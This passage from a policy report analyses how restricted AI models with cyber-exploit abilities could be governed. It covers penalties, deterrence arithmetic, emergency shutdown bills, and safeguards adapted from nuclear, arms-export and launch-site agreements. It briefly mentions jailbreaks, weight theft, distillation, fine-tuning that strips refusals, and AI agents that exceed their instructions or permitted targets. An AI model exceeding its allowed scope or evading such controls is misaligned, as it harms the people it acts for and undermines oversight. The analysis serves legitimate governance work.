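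The White House has promoted a weaker form of outside scrutiny. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary one-page document. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls on the models, a team that checks whether those controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers. Kumari points out in *US AI accord* that there is no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method.

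The companies agreed on a timetable at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December. According to CNA (2026), they are to form the internal team and hire the external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have the board committee meet by that date too. The auditors could therefore start work a month before the companies settle the standards to audit against.

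These auditors can confirm that a company monitors its models and responds to alarms, but testers like AISI will still be needed to find out whether a model can break into a network. Under the reported terms, foreign governments also have no say in choosing the auditor and no right to see the results. A British or European official who wants to know whether a company's controls work will have to ask the company for the auditor's report, just as AISI has to ask for access to the model.

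## Penalties for a breach and protection against a sudden cut-off

An access agreement restrains users only if they stand to lose something by breaking it. A safeguard is enforceable when it has a duty, a way to detect breaches, someone entitled to act on them, and a consequence that can be imposed on the violator.

Many promises in access agreements lack at least one of these. Suppose a ministry promises not to pass exploits to its country's intelligence service. The duty is clear and the provider may suspend the ministry for breaking it, but nobody outside the government can detect a handover, so a larger fine would not help. If a key is stolen, the provider can detect the misuse and close the account, but the customer loses its access while the thief looks for another key.

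### Penalties against a foreign state

Suspending access is the simplest penalty. The provider sees the breach in its own logs, the contract lets it act, and it can close the account in minutes without going to court. State immunity doesn't prevent this, because the provider is refusing to serve the state rather than suing it. But suspension only prevents future use. Some nuclear agreements let a supplier demand its material back, but a provider can't retrieve an exploit that a ministry has already copied. If the ministry holds the weights in its own building, the provider may be unable to suspend access remotely. The provider may also hesitate, since the ministry's government could retaliate by banning its products or arresting its local staff.

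A contract claim can recover money for harm already done. Suing a company in Frankfurt is slow but ordinary litigation. A state can plead immunity, although the US Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act lets American courts hear claims based on a state's commercial activity. In *Republic of Argentina v. Weltover* (1992), the Supreme Court held that an act is commercial if it is the kind of thing private companies do, whatever the state's purpose. Argentina's bonds therefore counted as commercial, even though it had issued them to help stabilise its currency. Companies also buy access to models, so a claim against a ministry for breaching an access contract could probably go ahead. A claim that the ministry had used the model to spy on someone would be much harder to bring.

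Collecting the money is harder, because the same statute protects most state property from seizure, including military property. Argentina's creditors ran into this problem after the country defaulted in 2001. In 2012 the hedge fund NML Capital persuaded a court in Ghana to detain an Argentine navy ship, but within three months an international tribunal ordered its release. NML settled with Argentina in 2016, after an American court had barred the country from paying other bondholders unless it paid NML too. The dispute had largely shut Argentina out of international bond markets, which probably did more to bring about the settlement than any attempt to seize property.

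A provider could avoid some of this trouble, such as searching for state property to seize, by requiring a deposit in advance. The ministry would agree to arbitration and pay the deposit to a neutral bank, which would release it to the provider if the arbitrator found a breach.

The statutory penalties for export violations are severe. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4819, a wilful violation can bring a criminal fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The maximum civil penalty for each violation was the higher of $374,474 (after the 2025 inflation adjustment) or twice the value of the transaction. Commerce can also take away the violator's export privileges. These penalties work best against the provider, whose staff and money are in the United States, and Anthropic obeyed Lutnick's June letter within hours.

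Export-control penalties work much less well against a foreign ministry. The Commerce Department would have to prove a violation of export law, which is difficult if ordinary hosted use isn't an export. A ministry can't be imprisoned, and its officials are out of reach if they stay in their own country. The law is also partly unsettled on whether a state body can claim immunity from prosecution. In a 2023 case about the Turkish state bank Halkbank, the Supreme Court held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act does not cover criminal cases, but left open whether older common-law immunity does. Commerce could instead block the ministry from receiving American chips and software, at some cost to American exporters.

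The US government can respond to a state's breach by protesting, expelling diplomats, sharing less intelligence or asking providers to cut off other ministries. But the state usually has no duty to the United States to follow the access terms, so a ministry that breaks its contract with Anthropic has not necessarily broken a promise to the US government. The evidence is also in the provider's logs, and officials may decide that one leaked exploit is not worth a quarrel with an ally that hosts American bases.

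Losing future access is therefore the penalty most likely to take effect against a foreign state. How much it deters the state depends on what that access is worth to it.

### When a breach does not pay

Suppose a user gains G from a breach, whether or not anyone notices. With probability p, the provider detects the breach. The user then loses continued access, worth V, and pays a penalty, F. The breach does not pay if

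p(V + F) > G.

In a hypothetical case, a foreign company could earn $15 million by selling exploits that it promised to keep to itself. Access to the model is worth $4 million a month to the company, which expects to wait 10 months before it can get the same ability elsewhere, so the value of the access it would lose, V, is $40 million. The penalty is $10 million and the chance of detection is one in two. The expected cost of the breach is therefore 0.5 × (40 + 10), or $25 million, which is more than the company would gain. A ministry with the same gain, but from which nobody can collect a penalty, would still be deterred because its expected cost is $20 million.

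A chance of detection above 30 per cent would deter the company, and one above 37.5 per cent would deter the ministry. No provider can confidently state its own detection rate, because it doesn't know how many breaches it has missed. Deterrence also depends on the violator having something to lose. A thief with a stolen key values the account only until the provider closes it, and an AI agent that exceeds its instructions may not consider its owner's losses.

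### How substitutes weaken the threat

The threat of suspension deters a user less when the user can get a similar model elsewhere. In July 2026, AISI estimated that two leading open-weight models trailed closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks. If the company and the ministry expect a substitute to be available after that time, V falls and the results change, even though the gain stays at $15 million and the chance of detection at one in two.

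| Months until a substitute | V | Expected cost to the company | Expected cost to the ministry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $40 million | $25 million | $20 million |
| 7 | $28 million | $19 million | $14 million |
| 4 | $16 million | $13 million | $8 million |

With a seven-month lead, the ministry would gain from the breach but the company would not. Both would gain if the lead were only four months. These figures also assume that the model is brand new. Four months into a seven-month lead, continued access is worth only $12 million, so the company would gain from a breach too.

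Substitutes also reduce some of the gains from a breach. A user that secretly resells access will earn less once its customers can download a comparable model. But a working exploit against a particular bank can keep its value until the bank fixes the flaw, even if comparable models are available by then.

A provider can restore some of its leverage by offering a series of models instead of one. If the ministry in the example expects to stay ahead of open-weight models for the full two years of an agreement, and each month is still worth $4 million, a breach at the start puts $96 million at risk. A deposit would also help, but it would need to be more than $2 million if the lead is seven months, and more than $14 million if it is four.

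An unreliable supply has the opposite effect, because cutting off honest users gives other users less reason to stay honest. Suppose the company thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that Washington will cut it off before it gets any benefit, however well it behaves. It will then value the seven-month lead at $16.8 million instead of $28 million, and the expected cost of a breach will fall from $19 million to $13.4 million.

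### The case against depending on revocable access

In June 2026, customers who had broken no rule lost access to two models overnight because of a dispute between Anthropic and its government. Many European politicians concluded that their countries should not depend on access that someone else can withdraw. In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis quotes or summarises several of them, including the French conservative Bruno Retailleau, who warned that others can unplug a dependent nation overnight, and former prime minister Édouard Philippe, who compared AI to electricity.

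A hospital that relies on a foreign model to find flaws in its software needs that model most during a wave of attacks. The provider's government is also most likely to restrict the model then, because the same ability is helping the attackers. A contract with the provider gives the hospital little protection, since the provider has to obey its own government first.

Christakis, a law professor at Grenoble, replies that the June order was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. Officials had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the models from everyone, including Americans. They then used export controls, which distinguish between Americans and foreigners, because these were the quickest legal tool available. In the 1990s, the United States likewise restricted exports of strong encryption but not its domestic use. He adds that giving up the best defensive models would immediately weaken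 European hospitals and banks.

His account of the motive is plausible for the first two weeks but less so for the last four days, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June restored access to Mythos 5 for more than 100 American institutions while foreign governments waited. The motive also matters little to a hospital whose model has stopped working. Christakis accepts that the dependence is real, and he criticises the secrecy, the lack of notice to allies and the use of nationality as a test of danger.

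Kerry compares the cut-off to the Snowden revelations of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. President Obama reassured Americans that the PRISM surveillance programme did not apply to US citizens, which alarmed people in other countries. The administration later declassified documents and added safeguards for foreigners, but European distrust lasted, and the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States. Kerry proposes "managed interdependence", in which countries build their own technology where that is feasible and useful, and cooperate on the rest. He argues that no country can develop AI entirely alone, which is a good objection to complete self-sufficiency but doesn't help a ministry decide what to do on the day its access ends.

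Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank that works on transatlantic policy, is more critical of Washington. She points out that customers had no warning, transition period or meaningful recourse, and says allies will remember that the United States can use AI access to pressure them. She wants the administration to explain who decides that a threat is serious enough, on what evidence, and through what process. Clear answers would let foreign customers estimate the risk and plan for it, though they would still depend on the United States for access.

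### Terms that would protect honest users

The most obvious protection is a notice period, which is reasonable when access ends for commercial or diplomatic reasons. A month would let a bank finish its repairs and move its work to another model. Notice is dangerous when the provider suspects the user, because the user could rush to copy as much as possible before access ends. If the model's safeguards have a flaw, the provider can immediately block the affected function and give notice before withdrawing anything else.

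Even when the evidence for a cut-off is secret, the provider can easily say whether the cause is the user's conduct, a flaw in the model or a government order. A user accused of misconduct can then show, for example, that a client had permitted a test, and a user cut off because of a government dispute knows that changing its own behaviour won't help. A stated reason would have given SK Telecom something specific to answer when it lost access to Mythos in June.

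An appeal should go to someone who did not make the original decision. In an emergency, the appeal has to come after the cut-off, so a deadline for deciding it matters more than a right to keep access in the meantime. A bank can cope with five days without a restricted model more easily than with an open-ended wait. A provider can offer an appeal against its own decisions, but it can't promise to reverse an order from the Commerce Department.

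Some users need continued service as well as a fair hearing. A power company could be less safe if it lost the model halfway through repairing its control systems. The provider and the governments concerned could list such users in advance and let them keep a limited service, such as one that scans their own code and suggests patches without writing exploits. A full exemption would be risky, because attackers would try hardest to steal the logins that still worked.

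A fallback model is probably the most useful protection, because it doesn't depend on winning a dispute. In June Anthropic's other models kept running, so customers who had tested their work on an older Claude model could return to it. They could not have done so if the order had covered the whole company, and even a second American provider would be no help if the US government restricted all American providers. To guard against that risk, a ministry needs an open-weight model already installed and tested on its own machines, even if that model is several months behind the frontier.

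A good fallback also makes suspension a weaker threat, since the user loses less. A provider that wants to keep its leverage should therefore supply a reliable fallback itself and promise it only to users who follow the terms. The provider can then withdraw the fallback after a breach, which it couldn't do with an open-weight model. Users who trust the promise will have less reason to build a complete alternative, although a careful ministry will probably maintain one anyway.

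### A ladder of remedies

In June the government went from a request to a worldwide restriction within about a day. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, proposes an independent review agency with four levels of response:

1. For a narrow jailbreak, the developer repairs the flaw and monitors use.
2. If the model gives moderate help to attackers, the developer narrows access and keeps fuller logs.
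3. If users can bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, the agency imposes temporary restrictions until the developer fixes them.
4. An acute threat to national security leads to an emergency order and a classified review.

In an emergency, the agency would have 72 hours to examine the claim before issuing a temporary order, and 30 days to produce a written determination with independent validation. The government would bear the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed a deadline. Rasser thinks 72 hours is enough because the agency would have tested the model before release and would only have to check a specific new claim. The June dispute partly involved such a claim, and evaluators could have tested fairly quickly whether weaker models produced the same exploit as Fable 5.

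The ladder still depends on someone choosing the right level. According to Rozenshtein, David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". Anthropic called it narrow. Sacks's description would put it at the third or fourth level, and Anthropic's at the first. Rasser would leave the choice to officials with fixed terms and protected funding. CAISI, which he wants to supply the technical staff, has roughly 30 employees, so the agency would need much more money to meet his deadlines.

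Two bills in the House of Representatives would give the government emergency powers with some of these limits. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a model that poses an "imminent catastrophic risk". The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would let the homeland security secretary act after an AI system has caused serious harm or escaped control.

| | Rasser's proposal | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
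|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | An independent agency | The commerce secretary | The homeland security secretary, after consulting Commerce and the director of national intelligence |
| What justifies an emergency order | A credible, acute threat | An imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in damage | A covered incident that has already happened |
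| Evidence | A 72-hour review, then independent validation | A preliminary determination, then a written finding | The secretary's determination that the incident occurred |
| Time limit | 30 days for the written determination | 45 days, then renewable periods of 90 days | None |
| Review | Courts | A hearing, then a federal court once the order is final | Reconsideration by the secretary, and a federal appeals court |

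#### The FRONTIER Act

The bill has the more detailed procedure. An order must describe the danger, the restrictions and the conditions for lifting them, and the secretary must lift it once those conditions are met. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the secretary decides in writing that there is no time. The developer then has 10 days to request a hearing, at which the secretary must justify the order. Some evidence would come from outside the government. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the largest developers must hire licensed independent verifiers, who have 72 hours to report any imminent catastrophic risk to the secretary.

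Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and a wilful violation could bring 10 years in prison. An order can also cover models trained largely on the restricted model's answers after the order takes effect. This provision is useful against distillation, but it would be as hard to enforce against a laboratory in Shanghai as any other American penalty.

The bill would not have ruled out the June shutdown. The first order can last 45 days, and until a final order replaces it, courts can hear only constitutional objections. The June shutdown lasted 18 days, well within that period. An order may also apply to "categories of persons", so the secretary could exclude foreigners again.

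The bill bars the use of any other law to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lutnick could avoid this clause by giving a different reason, such as the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence that he cited in June. Conner's proposal for the Center for American Progress would close that gap by requiring disclosure and court review whatever legal authority the government uses. He also suggests letting Congress override a restriction.

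#### The AI Kill Switch Act

The Kill Switch bill has the better range of measures. The secretary would have to require developers to be able to shut a model down, cut off users or suspend particular accounts. The secretary would also have to consider requiring them to be able to slow the model down, disable one ability, or move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. This would include considering whether such a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure. When the government issues an order, the developer would have to tell users, as far as practicable, about the order and its likely effect on them.

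Its procedural protections are weaker. The developer has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, and the request fails if the secretary doesn't answer within five days. The developer can go to court within 60 days, but the order has no expiry date. Defying an order could cost $20 million a day.

The bill would probably not have applied in June, because it does not cover a jailbreak that has harmed nobody. It may also not cover the Hugging Face breach, the attack that increased support for it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach began in an internal OpenAI test with an unreleased model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents during structured testing.

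Both bills give the developer the right to contest an order. A company like Legion might still try to sue over a final order, but neither bill gives customers a right to a hearing, a fallback, or compensation. A foreign hospital would depend on its provider to object, and in June Anthropic chose to negotiate instead.

Combining the two bills would be better than passing either alone. The FRONTIER Act's written findings and time limits would restrain the government, while the Kill Switch bill's partial measures and notices would help users. Congress would still need to add a way for affected customers to be heard and a rule requiring officials to try the narrowest adequate measure first.

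#### Where the bills stand

Sponsors introduced both bills on 23 July 2026, and neither had become law by the end of November. The Kill Switch bill, H.R. 9917, was then in the House Homeland Security Committee. Its sponsor, Ted Lieu, who joins the Democratic leadership in January, wants the House to pass it before this Congress ends.

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, went mainly to the Energy and Commerce Committee. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, had hoped for a hearing in November and said the bill could become part of a package ready for a vote in December. But its sponsors are still arguing over how far it should override state laws. On 19 November his co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, published an outline that would keep stricter state rules in force. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*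 (2026) reported ten days later that she had not released the full text. If Congress doesn't pass the bills before its term ends on 3 January 2027, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

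## Protections from nuclear, arms and space-launch agreements

The two bills would limit what American officials can do to developers, but they would impose no duties on a foreign ministry that uses a restricted model. Governments accept such duties when they buy American reactors or missiles, or host American rocket launches. Some of the protections in those agreements would also work for AI models, but others depend on physical properties of uranium or missiles that computer files don't have.

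### A test for borrowed protections

The older protections rely on some combination of five things:

1. Inspectors can count the item and notice if some of it is missing.
2. The item is hard to copy, so a recipient who gives it back no longer has it.
3. Misuse leaves visible traces, such as a large new building or radioactive dust.
4. The supplier keeps some control after delivery, for example as the only source of spare parts.
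5. The recipient is willing to let inspectors in.

A protection from these agreements works for AI models if the conditions it relied on also hold for models, or if something else can replace those conditions. The answer is often different for hosted access than for model weights held abroad.

With hosted access, the provider keeps the model, so it has no copies to count or recover. Instead of inspecting and controlling the model after delivery, the provider can log use and close accounts, which requires less cooperation from the user. These measures don't control the model's answers once the user receives them, because the user can copy them freely and use them out of the provider's sight.

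Most of these protections would work poorly for model weights held abroad. An inspector can count the drives in a building but can't tell how many copies of a file exist. Running a stolen copy takes chips and electricity, but an outside observer can't tell what a few racks of servers are running. The host can also disconnect the machines from the provider, so protection depends almost entirely on the recipient's willingness to be inspected.

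### Section 123 agreements

Section 123 of the US Atomic Energy Act requires an agreement between governments before American companies can export reactors, critical reactor parts or nuclear fuel to a country. Kerr and Nikitin (2026) explain in *Nuclear Cooperation with Other Countries* that an agreement permits trade, but each export still needs a licence or other authorisation. An agreement must meet nine conditions unless the president grants an exemption, and Congress has 90 days of continuous session to review it.

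The agreement with the United Arab Emirates, which took effect in December 2009, shows how these conditions work (U.S. Congress, *Agreement for Cooperation Between the Government of the United States*, 2009). Article 9 forbids the Emirates to use anything supplied under the agreement for nuclear explosives or "for any military purpose", though a reactor may feed a power grid that serves a military base. Article 10 requires the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to inspect all nuclear activity in the country, including activity unrelated to American supplies. If the IAEA stopped inspecting, the United States could demand records and send its own inspectors, whom the Emirates could not unreasonably refuse.

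The Emirates also had to bring an Additional Protocol into force before the United States would license the first export. The protocol lets IAEA inspectors investigate sites that a state has not declared. Without one, they are in practice limited to declared sites and activities.

Under Article 5, the Emirates need American consent to send supplied items, or nuclear fuel made with them, abroad. Article 6 requires consent to enrich supplied uranium, a process that can turn reactor fuel into weapons material, or to reprocess used fuel to extract plutonium. Article 7 bans enrichment and reprocessing plants on Emirati territory, which the Act does not require. Article 8 requires the Emirates to guard the material at least as well as the IAEA recommends.

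After a serious breach, Article 13 lets the United States stop cooperating, end the agreement with 90 days' notice and demand its material back. It must pay the fair market price for any material it removes. It must also consider whether the breach was deliberate and, if it wasn't, try to give the Emirates a reasonable time to correct it. The main controls continue after the agreement ends, for as long as the material is in the country and still usable.

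#### What would transfer

The procedural parts of Article 13 transfer most easily, because notice and a chance to correct an honest mistake don't depend on anything physical. A bank whose AI agent went beyond its permitted targets could get both. An access agreement could also include the rule that duties outlast it. A ministry would then still be bound not to pass on an exploit after its access ended, although the provider couldn't check whether it complied.

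The right of return, which lets a supplier demand its nuclear fuel back, works poorly for model weights because a ministry could return a drive and keep a copy. For hosted access, the provider doesn't need this right because it can close the account without the user's help.

Fine-tuning is probably the closest equivalent to enrichment, since it can remove a model's refusals. A provider that hosts the model can forbid fine-tuning or do it under its own supervision. If the weights are abroad, the recipient can promise to ask first, as in Article 6, but that promise is much harder to check because a model can be fine-tuned on the same chips that run it. A state can credibly promise not to have an enrichment plant because such a plant is a large industrial site full of specialised equipment.

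Article 5 covers nuclear fuel produced with American supplies as well as the supplies themselves. An access agreement could likewise cover distilled models, which are trained on the restricted model's answers. The nuclear rule applies proportionally to mixtures. If a quarter of the fuel in a non-American reactor came from the United States, American consent rights would apply to a quarter of the plutonium it produced. A distilled model can't be divided that way, so the agreement would have to set a threshold above which the whole model counts as derived.

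In return for these promises, the United States agreed to try to ensure a reliable fuel supply and to treat the Emirates no worse than any other non-nuclear-weapon state in the Middle East with a similar agreement. Such commitments could also be useful in agreements on AI models, since foreign customers' main complaint in June was unreliable supply.

The Emirati terms have been hard to repeat. American officials called them a "gold standard", but in 2013 the Obama administration decided not to require every partner to give up enrichment and reprocessing, and Vietnam's 2014 agreement does not ban either. The Arms Control Association also reports an objection that the restriction did not apply to other potential suppliers, such as France. A ministry that dislikes an American AI provider's conditions can similarly turn to another provider or install an open-weight model.

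#### A closer precedent for hosted access

The 123 system mainly controls material and equipment. Kerr and Nikitin note that companies can send most nuclear information abroad without a 123 agreement, unless it is "restricted data", a legal category that includes weapon design. A separate system, Part 810, covers unclassified technology and services, such as reactor designs and staff training. The energy secretary gives general authorisation for some activities, in some cases only for a list of approved countries, and requires specific authorisation for others. Companies must report what they do under these authorisations.

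Hosted access is more like technical training than a shipment of uranium, so Part 810 is the better nuclear model. A government could give general authorisation for defensive work for customers in listed countries, require individual approval for the most dangerous functions, and have providers report both. The list of countries would give a hospital in Toronto more certainty than it had in June, but it would not keep out front companies.

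### What inspectors could count

The IAEA checks a state's promises by accounting for its nuclear material. At a plant that handles loose material, inspectors take the opening stock, add receipts, subtract shipments, and compare the result with the amount they measure. A plant that starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 40 and ships 30 should have 110. If inspectors measure 109, they have to decide whether the missing kilogram is a measurement error or a theft.

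How much a missing kilogram of plutonium matters depends on the "significant quantity", which the IAEA's safeguards glossary defines as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive. A significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in the low-enriched uranium that most power reactors use. The missing kilogram is therefore an eighth of a significant quantity.

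Inspectors also need to detect a diversion early enough to respond. The IAEA defines detection time as an estimate of the time available to detect a step towards a weapon, and it bases its deadlines on how long it would take to convert the diverted material into bomb components. Conversion would take 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal, 1 to 3 months for plutonium in used fuel, and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors have to check material more often if it can be converted faster. They look for both a single large diversion and a series of small ones that add up to a significant quantity.

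The same accounts would be useless for copies of model weights, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If a data centre starts the year with one copy, receives none and ships none, the original will still be there at the end of the year and match its accounts, even if a technician copied the file in March.

Inspectors could instead measure the data leaving the building. In the earlier example, a limit on outgoing traffic meant that a thief would need six months to extract a one-terabyte model. Monthly checks would reveal a steady leak after about a sixth of the model's weights had gone, which is probably too little to be of much use. The IAEA takes a similar approach when it plans inspections around quantities of nuclear material and detection times. Traffic checks would miss a drive carried out by hand, so the building would also need guards and searches.

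A provider of hosted access could count exchanges to look for distillation. Suppose it decided that 100,000 exchanges about writing exploits were enough to copy a useful part of the ability. A customer that sent 500 a day would need 200 days, so a monthly review would be frequent enough. Fifty accounts working together, each at that rate, would need only four days, so the provider would have to add up the exchanges of all accounts that might share an owner. Nuclear inspectors similarly must watch for a plant that borrows material from another site to hide a shortage. No one has established the right threshold, and it would differ between abilities.

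Counting works worst for exploits. One exploit for a widely used program can cause serious harm, so the significant quantity is one. An exploit is also ready to use, which leaves no conversion time in which to detect the theft. The provider has to decide beforehand whether to let the model write the exploit at all, because discovering the theft a month later would be too late.

Any threshold would also depend partly on money. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, points out that the US Energy Department uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's figure. If the IAEA adopted the lower figure, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which would be difficult because it is chronically underfunded. A provider that loses customers when it investigates them has a similar reason to choose a lenient threshold, so someone else should approve the threshold.

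### Monitoring exported weapons

Countries that receive weapons from the US government promise to use them only for authorised purposes, keep them secure, and not pass them on without US consent. Under the Arms Export Control Act, a substantial violation makes the recipient ineligible for further deliveries until the president finds that the violation has stopped and accepts assurances that it won't happen again.

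GAO's *U.S. Arms Transfers* (2025) describes Golden Sentry, the programme through which the Defense Department monitors government-to-government transfers. Staff at American embassies make at least one routine check each quarter, usually while visiting a base for another reason. Sensitive items such as night-vision devices get an annual inventory by serial number and an inspection of their storage site. One official told GAO that he always looked at the seals on missile containers and, if a seal was broken, checked the missile for tampering. Another noticed markings on American vehicles that suggested the recipient had moved the vehicles to an unauthorised unit.

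Such checks depend on adequate staffing. The Pentagon's inspector general sampled 303 sensitive items in Ukraine and found that American or Ukrainian personnel had properly inventoried fewer than half, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon watchdog raps delinquent tracking of over 1b in high tech weapons* (2024). A later audit found gaps in the tracking of military aid to Israel, which Defense News' *Over 13 billion in US military aid to Israel improperly tracked* (2025) attributes to limited staff and changed conditions in the country. In dangerous places, the Pentagon now lets recipients count the items themselves and report the results.

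Problems can also go unaddressed after they are detected. By February 2025 the Defense Department was tracking more than 150 incidents, but the State Department, which is supposed to investigate them, had reported three violations to Congress since 2019. It could not show GAO that it had decided whether most of the others had to be reported. Officials gathered evidence and resolved one case but did nothing about another. The June letters required Anthropic to report malicious activity but, as far as the published accounts show, no one in government had to act on the reports by a deadline.

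#### Blue Lantern

The State Department monitors commercial arms exports through a programme called Blue Lantern. Officials can check a foreign buyer before granting a licence, before shipment or after delivery. They found problems in 123 of the 341 cases they closed in fiscal year 2024, or 36 per cent, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Export Checks Find Continued Problems*. The law firm's *Defense Export Checks Find Compliance Improvements* gives a rate of 27 per cent for more than 350 cases in fiscal 2025. Blue Lantern targets suspicious transactions, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Obtains Data on Arms Export End-use Monitoring*, so these rates aren't estimates for all arms exports.

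The most common problem in both years was a refusal to cooperate, with 32 cases in 2024 and 55 in 2025. Unauthorised re-export or retransfer was found in only four cases in 2024. So the checks mostly identified buyers who would not answer questions, or about whom officials had unfavourable information, and seldom found weapons that had been passed on without authorisation. This is still useful if officials then refuse the licence, but it is weak evidence of how often approved buyers pass weapons on.

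The pre-licence checks are the easiest part of Blue Lantern to copy. Officials confirm that the buyer exists, that it ordered the goods and that it has somewhere secure to keep them. Model providers already do something similar when they check business registrations, and embassy staff could visit an unfamiliar security firm before it got access to a restricted model. Those staff would need some training, since judging a penetration tester's credentials is probably harder than checking a warehouse. The State Department Office of Inspector General found no standard training programme for the overseas officers who do the arms checks.

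### R Street's objection

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets, argues that this kind of monitoring can't work for hosted models. It says export controls work only where there are physical chokepoints. With physical goods, officials can track serial numbers, assess storage sites and visit the buyer, but a cloud model has no inventory to track or site to inspect. A user can hide their location with a virtual private network, and an American can forward the model's answers to a foreigner.

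R Street's claim is too broad as a description of the law. Blue Lantern covers exports of technical data and services as well as hardware, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *End-use monitoring*. But monitoring intangible exports seems difficult in practice. GAO's *Export Controls* found that the State Department lacked readily available data on defence services, so pointing to the legal power is not a strong reply to R Street.

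Officials inventory missiles sent to countries such as Ukraine because someone may have resold them. A hosted model stays on the provider's machines, so no one needs to travel abroad to check that it is still there.

Hosted access is easier to monitor than transferred weapons in one respect, because a hosted model's logs show what a user asked it to do, even if the purpose is sometimes unclear. GAO found in 2022 that Golden Sentry's checks were not designed to detect whether recipients used weapons for unauthorised purposes.

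R Street is right about the answers. Once a user has an exploit, the provider has no serial number to look for. If the same code later turned up in an attack, the provider might identify the customer that leaked it by searching its records for a match, but only if it still had the records and nobody had rewritten the code. The provider can therefore enforce a rule on retransfer when a customer shares its account, but must rely mostly on trust when the customer shares an exploit.

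The identity objection was much stronger against the June order than against today's programmes for restricted models. R Street described a service that asked for an email address and a registration form. Anthropic and OpenAI now verify applicants to their cyber programmes, though they don't verify the nationality of every team member.

When model weights are held abroad, inspectors could visit the building in the host country and count its numbered chips and drives. The physical inventory that R Street considers essential would therefore be possible, but the main concern is whether someone has copied the weights, and neither an inventory nor a remote location check would reveal that.

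### Guarded launch sites

Technology Safeguards Agreements come closer to solving the copying problem, because they are meant to stop the host country from examining the technology at all. The United States signs them with countries that plan to host launches of American rockets or satellites, including New Zealand, Brazil, Britain and Australia. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit uses much of the same technology as a long-range missile, so the United States wants the host to provide a launch site without learning how the rocket works.

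The 2019 agreement between the United States and Brazil covers the Alcântara launch centre on Brazil's north coast. It distinguishes "Controlled Areas" from "Restricted Areas", and the United States decides who may enter the Restricted Areas. Brazilian staff enter them under American supervision. American equipment arrives in sealed containers. If a launch is cancelled, the equipment goes back to the United States, and if a rocket crashes, Brazil must let Americans help recover and return the debris.

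These protections depend heavily on the host country's consent. Brazil signed a space-launch agreement with the United States in 2000, but opponents saw its American-controlled areas as a surrender of sovereignty, and it never took effect. Brazil accepted a similar agreement later, partly because it wanted the income from commercial launches.

A provider could run a restricted model abroad in a similar way. Its server room would be a restricted area inside a local data centre. The provider or the US government would approve the guards, and local electricians would enter only with an escort. Cameras would cover the racks, and staff would destroy broken drives on the premises in front of a witness.

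American cloud companies already control access to many of their foreign buildings, so guards alone would add little. An agreement would add the host state's promise to keep its police and officials out, or to let them enter only under agreed rules. The state could still break that promise, but it would be breaking its word to the United States, and a raid on a guarded room is hard to disguise. It could hide an order to a local technician much more easily, which is a good reason to keep local technicians away from the machines.

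This arrangement would also give the provider good reason to believe that removing the drives ends the host's access. If the provider's staff have watched the drives from arrival to departure, nobody should have had a chance to copy them. A host left alone with the drives for even one night could have copied them, so their return would prove very little.

Server rooms are harder to protect than launch pads in other ways. A rocket may be on site for a few weeks before it flies, while a model could run in a server room for years, so the guards would have to avoid mistakes for much longer. The room also has to be connected to its users, and a thief could send the weights out through that connection without passing the guards. The provider would still need encryption, attestation and limits on outgoing data.

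The host's motives also differ. Brazil can earn money from a launch without handling the American rocket, but a ministry that hosts a model wants to use it, and may want to keep its prompts secret from the Americans guarding the machines. Encryption in use can help, but a defence ministry is unlikely to accept American guards on its classified network. The launch-site arrangement would better suit a commercial data centre in the Gulf, where American companies are already due to operate the machines.

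### The protections compared

| Protection | What it relied on | Hosted access | Weights abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaceful-use promise | Inspections and visible traces of misuse | Useful, because logs show requests, though not what users do with the answers | Weak without an independent monitor on site |
| Material accounting | Countable material that is hard to copy | Can reveal distillation, but not the theft of one exploit | Can measure outgoing data, but can't count copies |
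| Consent to onward transfer | Countable items and a willing recipient | Good for accounts, weak for answers | Weak, because a copy leaves no gap |
| Consent to enrichment | Large, specialised plants | The provider controls fine-tuning itself | The recipient can fine-tune in secret |
| Physical security | A building that inspectors can visit | Applies to the provider's own sites | Good against thieves, poor against the host state |
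| Right of return | No copy left behind | Unnecessary for the model, impossible for answers | Works only if the provider's guards never lost sight of the drives |
| Serial-number checks and seals | Physical items and regular visits | Unnecessary | Show that the hardware is present and unopened |
| Checks before a licence | A buyer willing to answer questions | Transfer well | Transfer well, but don't protect the weights after delivery |
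| Restricted areas and escorts | The host's consent and constant guarding | Unnecessary abroad | The best of these protections for a commercial site |
| Notice and a chance to correct mistakes | Good faith on both sides | Transfer well | Transfer, but notice gives a dishonest host time to copy the weights |

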